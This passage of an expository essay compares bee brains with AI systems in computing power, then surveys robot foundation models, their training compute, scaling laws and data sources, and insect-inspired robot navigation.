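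The bees also scored about 60 per cent when the correct picture was identical to the sample, so recognising categories can't have been their main difficulty. Shor suspects it was poor eyesight. She estimates that each of a bee's eyes has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels, and that each picture filled so little of the view that the bee saw it at about 20 by 20 pixels.

For the machine, she looked for published results on pictures of similar sharpness and chose CIFAR-FS, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in a hundred categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. Models tested on it usually choose among five categories after seeing one example of each. The bees had four choices, so she used a simple formula to estimate that they would score about 55 per cent with five. The models scored from about 70 to about 90 per cent. She took the weakest, a 2019 model by Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues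 that scored 72.8 per cent, because its score was closest to the bees'.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Shor estimated the model's computing from a similar but larger network, which needs about 5 × 10⁸ operations for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Scaling down for fewer layers and a smaller picture gave her 2 × 10⁷. (Her formula has 122 pixels where it should have 112. Correcting that gives nearly 3 × 10⁷, which makes little difference.)

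The bee's figure takes more steps, and she borrowed most of the inputs from Carlsmith's work on the human brain:

1. A bee has about a billion synapses. At 0.3 spikes per second and 10 operations per spike, they account for 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
2. It has about a million neurons. At 10⁴ FLOP/s each to determine when they fire, they account for 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
3. The mushroom bodies, which are regions of the insect brain involved in learning, contain about a third of the neurons. A third of the total is roughly 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
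4. The bee takes about five seconds to choose, so one choice uses 2 × 10¹⁰ operations.

The bee therefore uses about 1,000 times as much computing per picture as the model, and scores lower. Shor had expected the bees to do better.

The factor of 1,000 is very uncertain. It assumes that the bee spent five seconds choosing, a figure Shor calls somewhat arbitrary. She worked out from the experiment's timetable that a whole visit took at most about 30 seconds, then guessed how much of that time the bee spent choosing. If the bee took one second, the factor falls to 200. The neuron figures add more uncertainty. The low ends of Carlsmith's ranges give a factor of about 17, and the high ends give about 90,000. Shor concludes that a gap of 1,000 is comparable to the uncertainty in the brain estimates, and that the result is broadly consistent with Cotra's assumption.

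That seems generous, because a method that can give anything from 17 to 90,000 would seldom contradict the assumption that bees and models need roughly similar amounts of computing. The study gives good evidence that a small network can classify small pictures at least as well as a bee does in a maze, but much weaker evidence about how efficient a bee's brain is.

### What the comparison leaves out

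While a bee chooses a tube, it is also flying, avoiding walls and keeping track of where it is, whereas the model only classifies pictures. Shor considers this difference probably the largest bias against the bees. She illustrates the problem with human arithmetic. A person adding two numbers uses perhaps a few quadrillion times as much computing as a desktop computer does, but this shows only that brains did not evolve for adding.

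She counted only the mushroom bodies to allow for the bee's other work, but the mushroom bodies do other things too. Carlsmith guessed that between 0.3 and 10 per cent of the human visual cortex works on classifying images. If the same shares held for a bee's mushroom bodies, her factor of 1,000 would fall to between 3 and 100.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised related objections in the comments. Bees use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the model needs only the features that help with classification. Bees might also handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as stylized drawings, better than the model. Another commenter doubted this and remembered bees as surprisingly poor with abstract shapes, but Shor cited experiments in which they did well. In one, bees learned to distinguish symmetrical from asymmetrical patterns with about 85 per cent accuracy.

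Shah's other objection is that a bee might recognize the right picture 90 per cent of the time but land on it only 60 per cent of the time, because it sometimes wants to do something else. A model has no competing motives. This would explain why the bees did no better with identical pictures than with new ones, but so would Shor's suggestion that their vision was blurred. Repeating the test with larger pictures would help to separate the two explanations. The bees would see these pictures more sharply, which should raise their scores if eyesight is the problem but have little effect if motivation is.

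The model's builders know exactly which pictures it has seen, but evolution may have given the bees some prior knowledge of flowers and landscapes. Shor doubts that this gave them a large advantage, because they did no better with flowers than with the other pictures, and they saw the flowers from an unusual angle. Still, inherited knowledge may help to explain why bees need far fewer practice tasks than models do before they can handle a new one.

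Another commenter noted that Shor counted only the computing a model uses to classify a picture, though most of the computing goes into training it. Including training would raise the model's total enormously. A fair comparison would then also have to include the evolution that produced the bee's abilities, and nobody knows how to estimate the equivalent amount of computing.

Shah still thought the study useful, and offered what he called a wild guess about what it implies for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Taken at face value, the bee result suggests that such a system could run on a thousandth of the computing power of a human brain. Shah thought a twentieth more likely, because transformative work probably needs a broad understanding of the world and a model built for it could not be as specialized as a picture classifier.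 His guess concerns future AI and human brains, and he did not recalculate how bees compare with classifiers.

His reason for changing the number applies even more strongly to robots that have to live without help. The classifier needed little computing power because its builders could leave out everything a bee does except classify. A robot that had to live like a bee would need most of those other abilities too.

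### Should old claims count against new ones?

If clever people have wrongly announced insect-level machines before, that might be a reason to distrust anyone who announces them now. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel argued about this on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, in response to Kokotajlo's post about the "outside view". The term originally meant predicting an outcome from how similar cases turned out, without studying the details of the case at hand. Kokotajlo thought people had stretched the term so far that they should stop using it. Garfinkel, whose remarks the site collects under *All of bmg's Comments + Replies*, wanted to keep it, and used insects as an example of people giving the outside view too little weight.

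Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier he had often heard that AI had reached roughly insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached insect-level power. People concluded that human-level intelligence would arrive with human-level computing power, perhaps quite soon. Garfinkel thought they trusted this argument too much. Nobody had clearly defined insect-level intelligence or explained how to compare a program's behaviour with an insect's. Bostrom, Moravec and Brooks had also all seen something insect-like in machines from earlier decades.

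The person who replied thought Garfinkel was taking the old remarks too literally. In their view, "insect-level" often just meant "pretty dumb", Bostrom's sentence read like a throwaway joke, and Moravec probably had only simple behaviours in mind. The methods Bostrom was discussing, neural networks and genetic algorithms, need so much training that they could not plausibly have matched insects on 1970s computers. They thought his larger point, that early AI had failed because computers were too small, looked like "a great call" in hindsight.

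Garfinkel accepted some of this. He had not considered that Bostrom might be joking. He didn't think Moravec was joking, though Moravec's comparison was brief and not meant to be rigorous. Brooks was certainly serious, but as Garfinkel remembered it, he said only that his robots showed important aspects of insect intelligence or fell just short of it. Garfinkel ended with a narrower claim, that it is easy to see insect-level intelligence in a machine if one expects to find it, looks mainly at what machines already do well and never defines the term. He therefore thought new claims deserved suspicion, but less when someone has done the comparison carefully, and Shor's study looked to him like good work.

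The other commenter admitted to a similar impression, that simulated robots control their bodies about as well as insects do. This impression came from watching videos and reading a few book chapters on insect learning, and the commenter agreed that it belonged in the same category as Brooks's assessments of his own robots.

Garfinkel's narrower claim seems right. Three old cases are too few to give a failure rate, and they differ greatly: a passing remark, a graph with a few sentences of commentary, and years of building robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant, warned against treating loose analogies as statistics, and these cases are closer to analogies. They are still a good reason to ask what was measured before claiming that machines match animals.

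Shor did measure something, but the person who replied to Garfinkel pointed out that a similar study in the 1990s could have concluded that computer vision had already reached the level of bees. The comparison is hard to make, and the bees' formal score is not impressive. If the test might have given the same answer thirty years ago, it can't show when machines caught up, and it is very weak evidence about whether they are close to living like bees.

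### Testing the whole animal

One commenter on Shor's post suggested asking how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by combining many algorithms, for instance in a drone. That question would be much harder to study than picture matching, but it is closer to what people usually want to know.

A honeybee is an awkward standard for such a test because it depends on its colony. A solitary bee is fairer. A female mason bee finds a cavity, stocks it with pollen and nectar, and divides and seals it with mud, all without help from other bees. Her adult life lasts some weeks. A test against her might look like this:

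| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Place | Ten plots of open country that the robot's builders have never seen. Other people choose them after the builders have fixed the design and software. The plots have no chargers, markers or prepared building materials, and the robot gets no map. |
| Duration | Thirty days in whatever weather comes. The robot starts with one day's supply of energy. |
| Permitted help | Any amount of training elsewhere beforehand. After the start, no steering, rescue, repair, recharging, software updates or remote computing. |
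| Energy | On day thirty the robot still works and has at least as much stored energy as it started with. |
| Navigation | The robot returns to its shelter from its own trips, and also after an experimenter carries it to another part of the plot. |
| Construction | The robot makes a shelter from materials it finds on the plot, and the inside stays dry in rain. |
| Standard for passing | The share of robots that meet all three requirements in the same run is at least as high as the share of marked mason bees on the same plots that stay alive, find their way back and complete a nest cell. |

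The robot starts with little energy so that it can't pass just by carrying an enormous battery. Unlimited training beforehand is fair because evolution has already shaped the bee. The robot may also explore before anyone moves it, as young honeybees do on their orientation flights, but that time counts towards the thirty days, and the robot must power itself throughout.

The most important requirement is that one machine do everything in a single run. A box with a solar panel could sit in a field for a month and finish with a full battery. A drone with a good camera might find its way home, and a large machine might pile up earth. These three machines would show that engineers can solve parts of the problem, but none of them would have to choose between using its remaining charge on the roof and using it to reach a sunnier spot.

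Whether to allow satellite navigation is harder to decide. A strict test would forbid it, because bees have nothing like it and people built and maintain the satellites. But someone who wants a robot for farm work would see no reason to do without it. The sensible course is to test robots both with and without it and publish the results separately.

The test should not require every robot to succeed, since many bees die within a month, but it needs enough robots to estimate the success rate reliably. If eight robots out of ten passed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Testing fifty robots, five to a plot, would narrow that range considerably. Observers should also record when and why each robot fails, because one that runs out of power on the third day needs different improvements from one that gets lost or is still working on its roof on the twentieth.

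## How computing power becomes robot behaviour: training, data and reaction time

The thirty-day test allows any amount of training beforehand, and many robot builders now use training to turn computing power into behaviour. Brooks wrote the small programs that made Genghis walk, but builders today more often collect examples of a task and have a computer adjust a neural network until its output resembles the examples. A robot foundation model is a neural network that builders train on broad data and then use or adapt for many robot tasks. It needs computing power first in a data centre, for training, and then in a much smaller computer that has to run it fast enough to keep up with a moving robot.

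### From recorded examples to motor commands

In February 2025, the American robot maker Figure announced *Helix*, which controls the upper body of a humanoid robot using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. Its training began with teleoperation, in which people steered several robots through a variety of tasks for about 500 hours in total while the robots recorded their camera images and movements.

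The recordings lacked instructions, so Figure cut the video into clips and used a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, to generate a likely instruction for the action in each clip. This matched movements with commands without anyone writing them by hand.

Helix consists of two networks. The larger has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It began as a freely available vision-language model, so it could already connect words with pictures before it processed any of Figure's recordings. It condenses a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction into a list of numbers that represents the current goal. The smaller network has 80 million parameters. It uses that list and the same kinds of image and position data to produce targets for 35 separate movements of the wrists, fingers, torso and head. It also estimates how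 much of the task is complete, which makes it easier to run one task after another.

During training, a computer feeds a recorded moment through both networks and compares the movement they produce with the one the operator made. It then changes the parameters slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this for other recorded moments. The corrections pass through the small network into the large one, so the large network gradually learns to produce goals that the small one can use. Because this procedure rewards only resemblance to the operator, it treats any movement that differs from the operator's as an error, even one that would have worked better.

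On the robot, each network runs on its own low-power graphics chip. The large network updates the goal 7 to 9 times a second and the small one sends commands 200 times a second, so each goal is used for 22 to 29 commands. By the time the small network uses a goal, the scene has changed slightly. To account for this, Figure trained the two networks on images from slightly different times, with a gap that matched the delay on the real robot. Otherwise, the small network would have been trained on up-to-date goals but given outdated ones in use.

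Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of household objects that were not in the training recordings, though it gave no failure rate. When someone asked for "the desert item", a robot picked up a toy cactus. The connection between cactuses and deserts almost certainly came from the internet data, since five hundred hours of operators moving objects would teach a network very little about deserts. Gaining this kind of knowledge is the main reason for starting with a vision-language model.

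### Why delay limits the size of a model

A hand moving at one metre a second travels 5 millimetres between Helix's commands but about 12 centimetres between updates of the goal. A cup that falls off a table takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, which is enough time for Helix to issue about 80 commands and update the goal three times. Even a network that chose the right movement could not catch the cup if it took a second to respond.

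Larger networks take longer mainly because a chip has to fetch their parameters from memory every time it runs them. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor T5000, the on-board computer described earlier, reads 273 gigabytes a second. If each parameter takes up one byte, reading 80 million parameters takes about 0.3 milliseconds and reading 7 billion takes about 26 milliseconds. A robot that needs 200 commands a second has 5 milliseconds for each, in which the computer can read at most about 1.4 billion parameters, with no time left for anything else.

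Amazon's FAR-1, a robotics model with 62 billion parameters, is far above that limit. Reading its parameters once would take Thor 0.23 seconds, so the model could respond at most about four times a second if it uses all of them each time. *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that FAR-1 beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on certain visual tasks in Amazon's own evaluations. Helix's larger network needs this kind of skill, and four updates a second might be enough for it. But scores on visual tasks don't show whether a robot can complete a job, and a robot would still need something faster to control its fingers.

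Besides splitting the work between a slow network and a fast one, developers can deal with delay by having a large network plan several movements at once. This gives the network more time to compute the next set, but the robot moves without reacting to anything new until that set arrives. Developers can also run the network in a data centre, so that the robot's battery and frame don't limit the network's size. Dream Labs, which published *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), offers its model Dream-1 over the internet from $3 an hour. However, the connection adds its own delay and sometimes fails, and a robot running downstairs can't pause until the signal returns, as one folding towels could.

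Other developers keep the model small. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes the most advanced reasoning systems as good at planning but limited in practice by their delay and size. The company's own robot model has 7 billion parameters. It set a record on a leaderboard called RoboLab-120 with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model, and it ran up to 3.95 times as fast. Its developers trained it mostly on video before adapting it to predict actions, which suggests that the choice of training data can make up for a smaller network. (Some researchers go much further and copy the tiny circuits of insects, an approach that belongs with navigation.)

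Builders can also leave the choice between speed and quality until the robot is at work. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 6-billion-parameter model that can either predict only the robot's actions, which is fast, or also predict the scene's future appearance and shape. The same trained network does both, so a user could choose the fast setting for a moving target and the slow one for a delicate insertion.

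In most tests of robot software, nothing happens until the software finishes computing. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) introduced tests with deadlines, deliberate response delays and changing conditions. Its planning method succeeded in 96.5 per cent of attempts on four standard tasks, 87.7 per cent on the tests with deadlines and 73.8 per cent on those with changed conditions. The tests differ in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of time pressure alone. But success without a deadline is clearly a poor guide to how a robot will perform when its surroundings keep changing while it computes.

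### How much computing goes into training

Epoch AI compared the training compute of robot manipulation models with that of the largest AI models of any kind. It concluded that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1 per cent as much. These are some of its estimates, with each shown as a share of Grok 4, a language model from the company xAI and the largest entry in the data:

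| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.0002% |
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.02% |
| Helix | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, adapted for robot control | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
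| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

None of the robot models in the table reaches 1 per cent. Epoch AI's figure compares two trend lines, one fitted to the leading manipulation models and the other to the leading models of all kinds. In August 2025 the robot line was at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the overall line at 2.2 × 10²⁶, about a hundred times higher. The robot line is uncertain because it rests on only 14 models. Dividing the extremes of the two 90 per cent intervals puts it anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.5 per cent of the overall line. Both lines rose between four- and fivefold a year from 2018, so robotics was not catching up.

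Even the small shares in the table exaggerate how much computing went into learning to control robots, because Epoch AI counts all the computing used to train any parameters that affect what the robot does. PaLM-SayCan ranks highest among the robot models because it includes a large language model that its builders left unchanged. Only about 10²³ FLOP of GR00T-N1.5's training was specific to robotics, roughly a sixth of its total and 0.02 per cent of Grok 4's. That was the largest amount of robot-specific training, by computing used, that Epoch AI found in the ten models it checked.

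However, the estimates understate the total computing involved, because they exclude what developers use to produce training data. NVIDIA used its Cosmos models, which generate video of imagined scenes, to make data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. Training the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twenty times as much as training GR00T-N1 itself.

Epoch AI's survey ended in July 2025 and left out some models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because there was too little information for an estimate. Robot developers have since announced much larger models and data sets, but they publish parameter counts and hours of recordings more readily than training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of data) and then by six. If FAR-1 trained on 10 trillion tokens, which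 is purely an assumption, the result would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is six times the figure for GR00T-N1.5 but still below 1 per cent of Grok 4's, and the largest language models have probably grown since Grok 4.

Several of the organisations that build robot models also train enormous models of other kinds. Epoch AI therefore argues that they have the computers but can't yet use much more computing effectively on robots, probably because data are scarce and robot hardware is limited. If those limits eased, they could quickly apply a great deal of existing computing power to robots. The argument seems right, although the evidence for a data shortage comes from conversations with experts and public commentary, not from an experiment. The need to react quickly probably also limits how much computing is used, because a model small enough to run on a robot takes less computing to train.

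### What more data and more computing buy

A scaling law describes how a network's errors shrink as its builders increase the data, the number of parameters or the training compute. For robots it often takes this form:

error rate = (A / D)^α + E

D is the amount of data, and A is a constant that depends on the task and the network. The exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as data increases. E is the error that remains however much data the network gets. The formula can also be used for network size or computing, with D as the number of parameters or operations and new constants fitted. If E is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is twice as much when α is 1 and about a thousand times as much when α is 0.1.

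In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) looked for scaling laws in 327 research papers. About 13 per cent of the papers had tested the same system at different scales, and Sartor and Thompson fitted a curve to each test with at least three measurements. The median exponents were 0.217 for data, 0.172 for parameters and 0.105 for computing. At those rates, halving the error rate would take about 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters or 736 times the computing.

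The median best success rate in the tests was 70 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent means cutting the error rate by a factor of 30. With an exponent of 0.217, that would take about 6 million times as much data, which is too much for anyone to make robots reliable this way.

Halving the error would take six times the data on tasks that were in the training data, where the average exponent was 0.389, but nearly ninety times the data on unfamiliar tasks, where it was only 0.155. More examples of the same kind therefore help a factory robot much more than one that has to work in an unknown field.

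The numbers are rough. In a typical test, the largest data set was only ten times the size of the smallest, so a factor of 6 million is a huge extrapolation. The exponent for computing comes from a single paper, whose largest training run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, one eight-thousandth as much as Helix. Sartor and Thompson also analysed only exponents between 0 and 1, which excluded 13 per cent of the tests, including any in which adding resources made the robot worse. They find it promising that errors fall faster with scale in robotics than in language, but the two exponents aren't really comparable, because the robot figures measure failed tasks and the language figures measure how well a model predicts text.

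A year later the start-up Generalist tested scaling with far more data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports that models given more general training data, then trained further on particular tasks, made smaller errors in predicting the next movement, and that the errors followed a power law. Predictions improved on all sixteen sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. If that holds generally, it conflicts with the need to react quickly, because Thor could read only about 1 billion parameters 200 times a second.

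Generalist also measured task success, which accurate movement prediction doesn't guarantee, and found that robots succeeded more often when their models had more general training. Its next announcement, *GEN-1* (2026), compares three versions on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Models without general training succeeded 19 per cent of the time on average, GEN-0 reached 64 per cent and GEN-1 reached 99 per cent. The company chose the tasks and says that others it tried fell short of that level.

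More data can explain only a small part of the jump in success rate from 64 to 99 per cent. Between the two models, Generalist's data collection grew from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000. With Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, doubling the data would cut the failure rate from 36 per cent to about 31, but it fell to 1. Generalist also used more computing, better training methods, human guidance and practice on the tasks themselves. A forecast based only on the growth of robot data would have missed most of this improvement.

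### How large the data shortage is

Language models had an enormous head start because people had already written their training data for other reasons. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That is about 876 million hours of reading without a break. Counted the same way, Helix's 500 hours of training data come to three weeks, GEN-0's 270,000 hours to 31 years, and GEN-1's half a million hours to 57 years. Measured in hours, the text is about 1,750 times larger than the largest of these collections.

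Hours are a crude unit, however. An hour of robot data contains far more numbers than an hour of reading, but one second of a towel being folded looks much like the next. A robot model built on a vision-language model has already learned some things from text and pictures, so it may need much less robot data, although text doesn't record how hard to grip a wet glass. Robotics has relatively little data, but we can't tell from the factor of 1,750 how much would be enough.

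Generalist said in November 2025 that "robotics is no longer limited by data". It was then collecting over 10,000 hours of data a week, and at that rate it would take nearly 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure. If the amount collected each year doubled, starting from half a million hours, it would take about eleven years. Generalist's claim is easier to accept for the tasks it has chosen to train than for robots in general. In its own experiments, the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than the volume.

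### Four ways to get more data

Teleoperation gives the most direct examples, because the recorded movements are ones the robot can make, but it is slow. Sartor and Thompson point out that the data grow only in proportion to human working time, and that no robot can supply more than 24 hours a day. Ten thousand robots, each with an operator for eight hours every day, would need thirty years to match Goldberg's figure. Generalist adds that operators often move slowly and awkwardly, because they can't feel what the robot touches and the video reaches them late. More computing power does little to solve these problems, although it can be used to label the recordings, as Figure did with a vision-language model.

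Simulation turns computing power directly into training experience. A simulator can run many copies of a robot at once, day and night, and nothing breaks when one falls over. Figure trained the visual part of Helix's small network entirely in simulation before moving on to real recordings. But a model that works in the simulator often fails outside it, because the simulator gets friction, soft materials or lighting slightly wrong. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. More computing power can make a simulation more detailed, but someone still has to know how the real material behaves.

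Newer simulators learn this from recordings instead of equations written by programmers. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that process and generate text, images, video, sound and robot actions in a single system. Such a model can produce video of a task that nobody has filmed. But it is still limited by its training data, and a camera doesn't record the force of a grip, so a generated video could look convincing and still show a grip that would drop the glass.

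Human video is much cheaper to collect than robot recordings, but people and robots differ in shape and movement. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), from the robot foundation model company Physical Intelligence, describes a simple attempt to train a robot model on such video. The company used video from cameras that people wore and treated the people as one more type of robot, with their hand positions as the actions. It then further trained its existing model, π0.5, on a mix of this video and related robot recordings.

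It then tested the robot on four tasks in situations that appeared only in the human video. In one task, the robot recordings showed eggs being put into cartons, but only the human video showed them being sorted by colour. Adding the human video roughly doubled performance across the four tasks.

Physical Intelligence repeated the experiment with models that had already trained on larger or smaller shares of its robot data, and human video helped more when that earlier training was broader. In the egg task, a model without the video stopped improving once its earlier training covered about 60 per cent of the robot data, whereas a model with the video continued to improve. In models with little earlier training, images of people and images of robots produced quite different patterns of internal activity. With broader training the patterns overlapped, which may be why lessons from one could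 carry over to the other. Computing power therefore helps indirectly here, because it makes possible the broad training that makes cheap human video useful.

Generalist's experience suggests that a model may not need to train on robot data first. The general training of GEN-0 and GEN-1 used no robot recordings, only data from inexpensive devices that people wore while they worked. GEN-1 then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. The two companies recorded people in different ways, and Generalist designed its devices to capture physical interaction, so its data may be easier for a robot to use than ordinary video. A direct comparison on the same tasks would help settle this.

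Robots can also learn on the job, but Dream Labs says people won't buy a robot until it is useful, and making it useful takes data that only robots at work can provide. Car makers avoided this problem because people already drove cars, and the cars could record the driving. Dream Labs hopes to avoid it with a model that controls two-armed robots it has never trained on, so that a new robot is useful from the first day.

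Where robots already work in large numbers, collecting data takes little extra effort. Amazon trained a model called DeepFleet on millions of hours of records from the mobile robots in its warehouses. The model predicts how the robots will get in one another's way and helps to route them, which made the fleet 10 per cent more efficient. But those records cover only driving in prepared environments, so training on them won't enable a robot to handle objects such as eggs.

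Practice can make a robot better than its teachers, which imitation alone is unlikely to do. GEN-1 learned partly from its own attempts and became faster than the demonstrations it had trained on. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. Computing power can help a robot learn more from each attempt, but it can't speed up the physical attempt itself, and mistakes on the job break things. The time limit is particularly severe for a skill like surviving a month outdoors, where each complete attempt takes a month.

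### Evolution as training

Animals seem to avoid the data shortage. A young honeybee starts foraging after about two days of orientation flights. If its brain runs at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, one of the mid-range estimates, a summer worker that lives for six weeks performs about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations in its life. Training Helix took about 2 million times as many operations, but a robot running Helix can't go a day without human help.

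The usual explanation is that evolution did most of the bee's training, and the bee's own experience only adds local details such as the position of the nest. On this view, the largest part of the computation behind an insect's skills went into evolving them, and the speed of its brain doesn't measure that. Ajeya Cotra, who developed the biological anchors model, estimated evolution's total at about 10⁴¹ FLOP by adding up the activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons. That is about 200 trillion times the training compute of Grok 4.

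The main reply is that engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search, which was very wasteful. Natural selection acted on a nervous system only through whether the animal reproduced, and an animal with a well-designed brain could still be eaten before it did. Training gives far more detailed feedback. Helix's 500 hours of data contain 360 million moments, at 200 a second, and each one can be used to correct all 35 movements. Evolution also didn't select specifically for the skills that engineers want, so most of those 10⁴¹ operations went into animals doing something else.

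Engineers can also start from what evolution and human culture have already produced. A model trained on recordings of people's hands uses skills that took evolution a very long time to develop, without having to repeat evolution's search. The program itself may also be fairly small. Moravec put an insect's wiring at a few hundred million bits, the same order of magnitude as the 640 million bits in Helix's small network at eight bits per parameter.

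GEN-1 gives this reply some support, since it needed only one hour of robot data to learn both a task and the body it would use. But that hour came after half a million hours of general training, which did for the robot roughly what evolution did for the bee. Without general training, the average success rate was 19 per cent.

How well these shortcuts work also depends on the skill. People can demonstrate how to fold a box, and a computer can score each movement against theirs. But no one can show a six-legged machine with a small battery how to live in a field, and if a robot tries it, weeks may pass before it is clear which decision was the mistake. For that kind of skill, feedback is almost as slow and vague as it was in evolution, unless a simulator can speed it up. Engineers would also have to design a suitable body, which evolution developed together with the brain.

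Training a robot to live like a bee would therefore probably take far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, but certainly more than the 10¹⁶ FLOP a bee uses in its own lifetime. The figure could lie almost anywhere in the 25 orders of magnitude between these, depending on how much of the bee's life engineers can copy, demonstrate or simulate.

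## Finding the way

Of the three tests, engineers have copied insects most closely in getting home. Biologists have studied insect navigation for more than a century and can now trace parts of it to individual neurons. Small drones that use the same methods can return home using a few kilobytes of stored information, about as much as a page of text. The mainstream method in robotics is to build a detailed map, which takes far more computing but lets a robot go anywhere on the map.

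### How an insect gets home

An ant that has wandered in search of food can walk straight back to its nest, partly by path integration, which means keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. Desert ants measure distance by counting their steps and by how fast the ground moves past them (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots*, 2024). They get their direction from the sun and the pattern of polarized light in the sky. Their journeys can be up to a kilometre long.

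Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. Home is 30 metres west and 40 metres south of it. The straight line home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres long and points about 37° west of due south. This distance and direction together are the home vector, and following it saves the ant 20 metres compared with retracing its steps.

Suppose the ant misjudged its direction by 5° on the second leg and really walked slightly east of north. It follows the same home vector and ends up about 3.5 metres from the nest. If both legs were ten times as long, the same mistake would leave it 35 metres away.

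How quickly such errors grow depends largely on whether the animal or robot has a compass. Without one, it has to work out its heading by adding up its turns, and every small mistake stays in the total. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) used a drone without a compass, and its heading was off by about 5° after 100 seconds. They model the drift as a random walk, so the typical heading error grows with the square root of time. On a straight flight, the sideways error then grows with time to the power of 1.5, so a flight four times as long goes eight times as far off course. With a compass, the error in each reading is independent of the last and many errors cancel, so a flight four times as long goes only twice as far off course.

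Insects use the sky as a compass, but their readings are rough. The model that Ou and colleagues fitted to desert ants includes a random heading error of 57°, which is large but does not accumulate. For honeybees, they used an experiment in which bees flew to a feeding site 2,300 metres away and typically started searching about 200 metres from it. The bees had never visited the site and were following directions from another bee's dance, so some of the error probably came from the dance.

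Path integration needs only two running totals, one for east and one for north, but the insect brain seems to keep more. Webb describes a model, copied neuron by neuron from a brain region called the central complex, that adds up speed in eight directions. The extra totals make steering simpler because shifting the whole pattern of activity to one side or the other in effect rotates the home vector. The circuit can then compare a left turn with a right turn before the insect makes either. The model has worked on both wheeled and flying robots.

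Path integration can't correct its own errors, so insects also remember what places look like. Biologists agree less about how they do this. In the snapshot model, a bee remembers where landmarks appeared in its view at the goal, and later moves until they appear there again. *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation* (2024) cites work from 2003 in which a very crude comparison, the pixel-by-pixel difference in brightness between two images, was enough to guide the way home. This difference shrinks as the goal gets nearer, so the animal only has to keep moving in whichever direction reduces it.

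A snapshot is useful only near where the insect took it. For longer trips, the insect might store a chain of snapshots, or store all the views along a route in one network of neurons and head in whichever direction looks most familiar. *Direct learning of home vector direction for insect-inspired robot navigation* (2024) notes that a traveller following a remembered route can get completely lost after one wrong move, and that it repeats any detours from the outward trip on the way home.

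### Moving in order to see

Insects also have to avoid obstacles, and they judge distance partly from apparent motion. To a robot moving at one metre a second, a wall one metre to its side sweeps past at about 57° a second, and a wall two metres away at half that rate. Turning makes this difference harder to measure because it sweeps near and far objects across the eye at the same rate. Vlek (2024), in *Darting around with a tiny brain*, reports that insects get around this problem by flying straight, turning, and flying straight again. "If you don't have enough resources, you can simplify the problem with your behaviour," says Elisabetta Chicca, a physicist at the University of Groningen.

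Chicca's student Thorben Schoepe built a small wheeled robot with a model of the neurons involved. The robot always steers towards the area with the least apparent motion. In a corridor with randomly patterned walls, the nearer wall seems to move faster, so the robot turns away from it and ends up in the middle, as insects do. Chicca says the model will perform in all kinds of environments, but the tests with obstacles and small openings took place in simulation.

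Movement may also simplify what a bee has to recognise. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* (2025) describes a digital model of a bee's brain whose neurons became tuned to particular directions and movements by processing moving scenes, without rewards. The model was much better at telling a plus sign from a multiplication sign when it scanned only the lower half of each, as real bees do. The lower half of a plus sign is mostly one upright stroke, while that of a multiplication sign is two slanting ones, so a bee that looks there has less to learn. The team tested this on a computer, not on a robot, which would also have to cope with wind and a shaking camera.

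### Building a map while moving

A robot in an unfamiliar building needs a map to work out where it is, but it has to know where it is to draw the map. Simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM, does both at once. With a camera, it works roughly like this:

1. The software picks out distinctive points in the picture, such as the corners of a door, and tracks them from one frame to the next.
2. From the way the points shift, it calculates how the camera has moved and where each point is in three dimensions.
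3. It adds the points to the map, with an estimate of how uncertain each position is.
4. When the robot comes back to a place it has already mapped, the software compares the old and new estimates of its position and adjusts the whole map to remove the difference.

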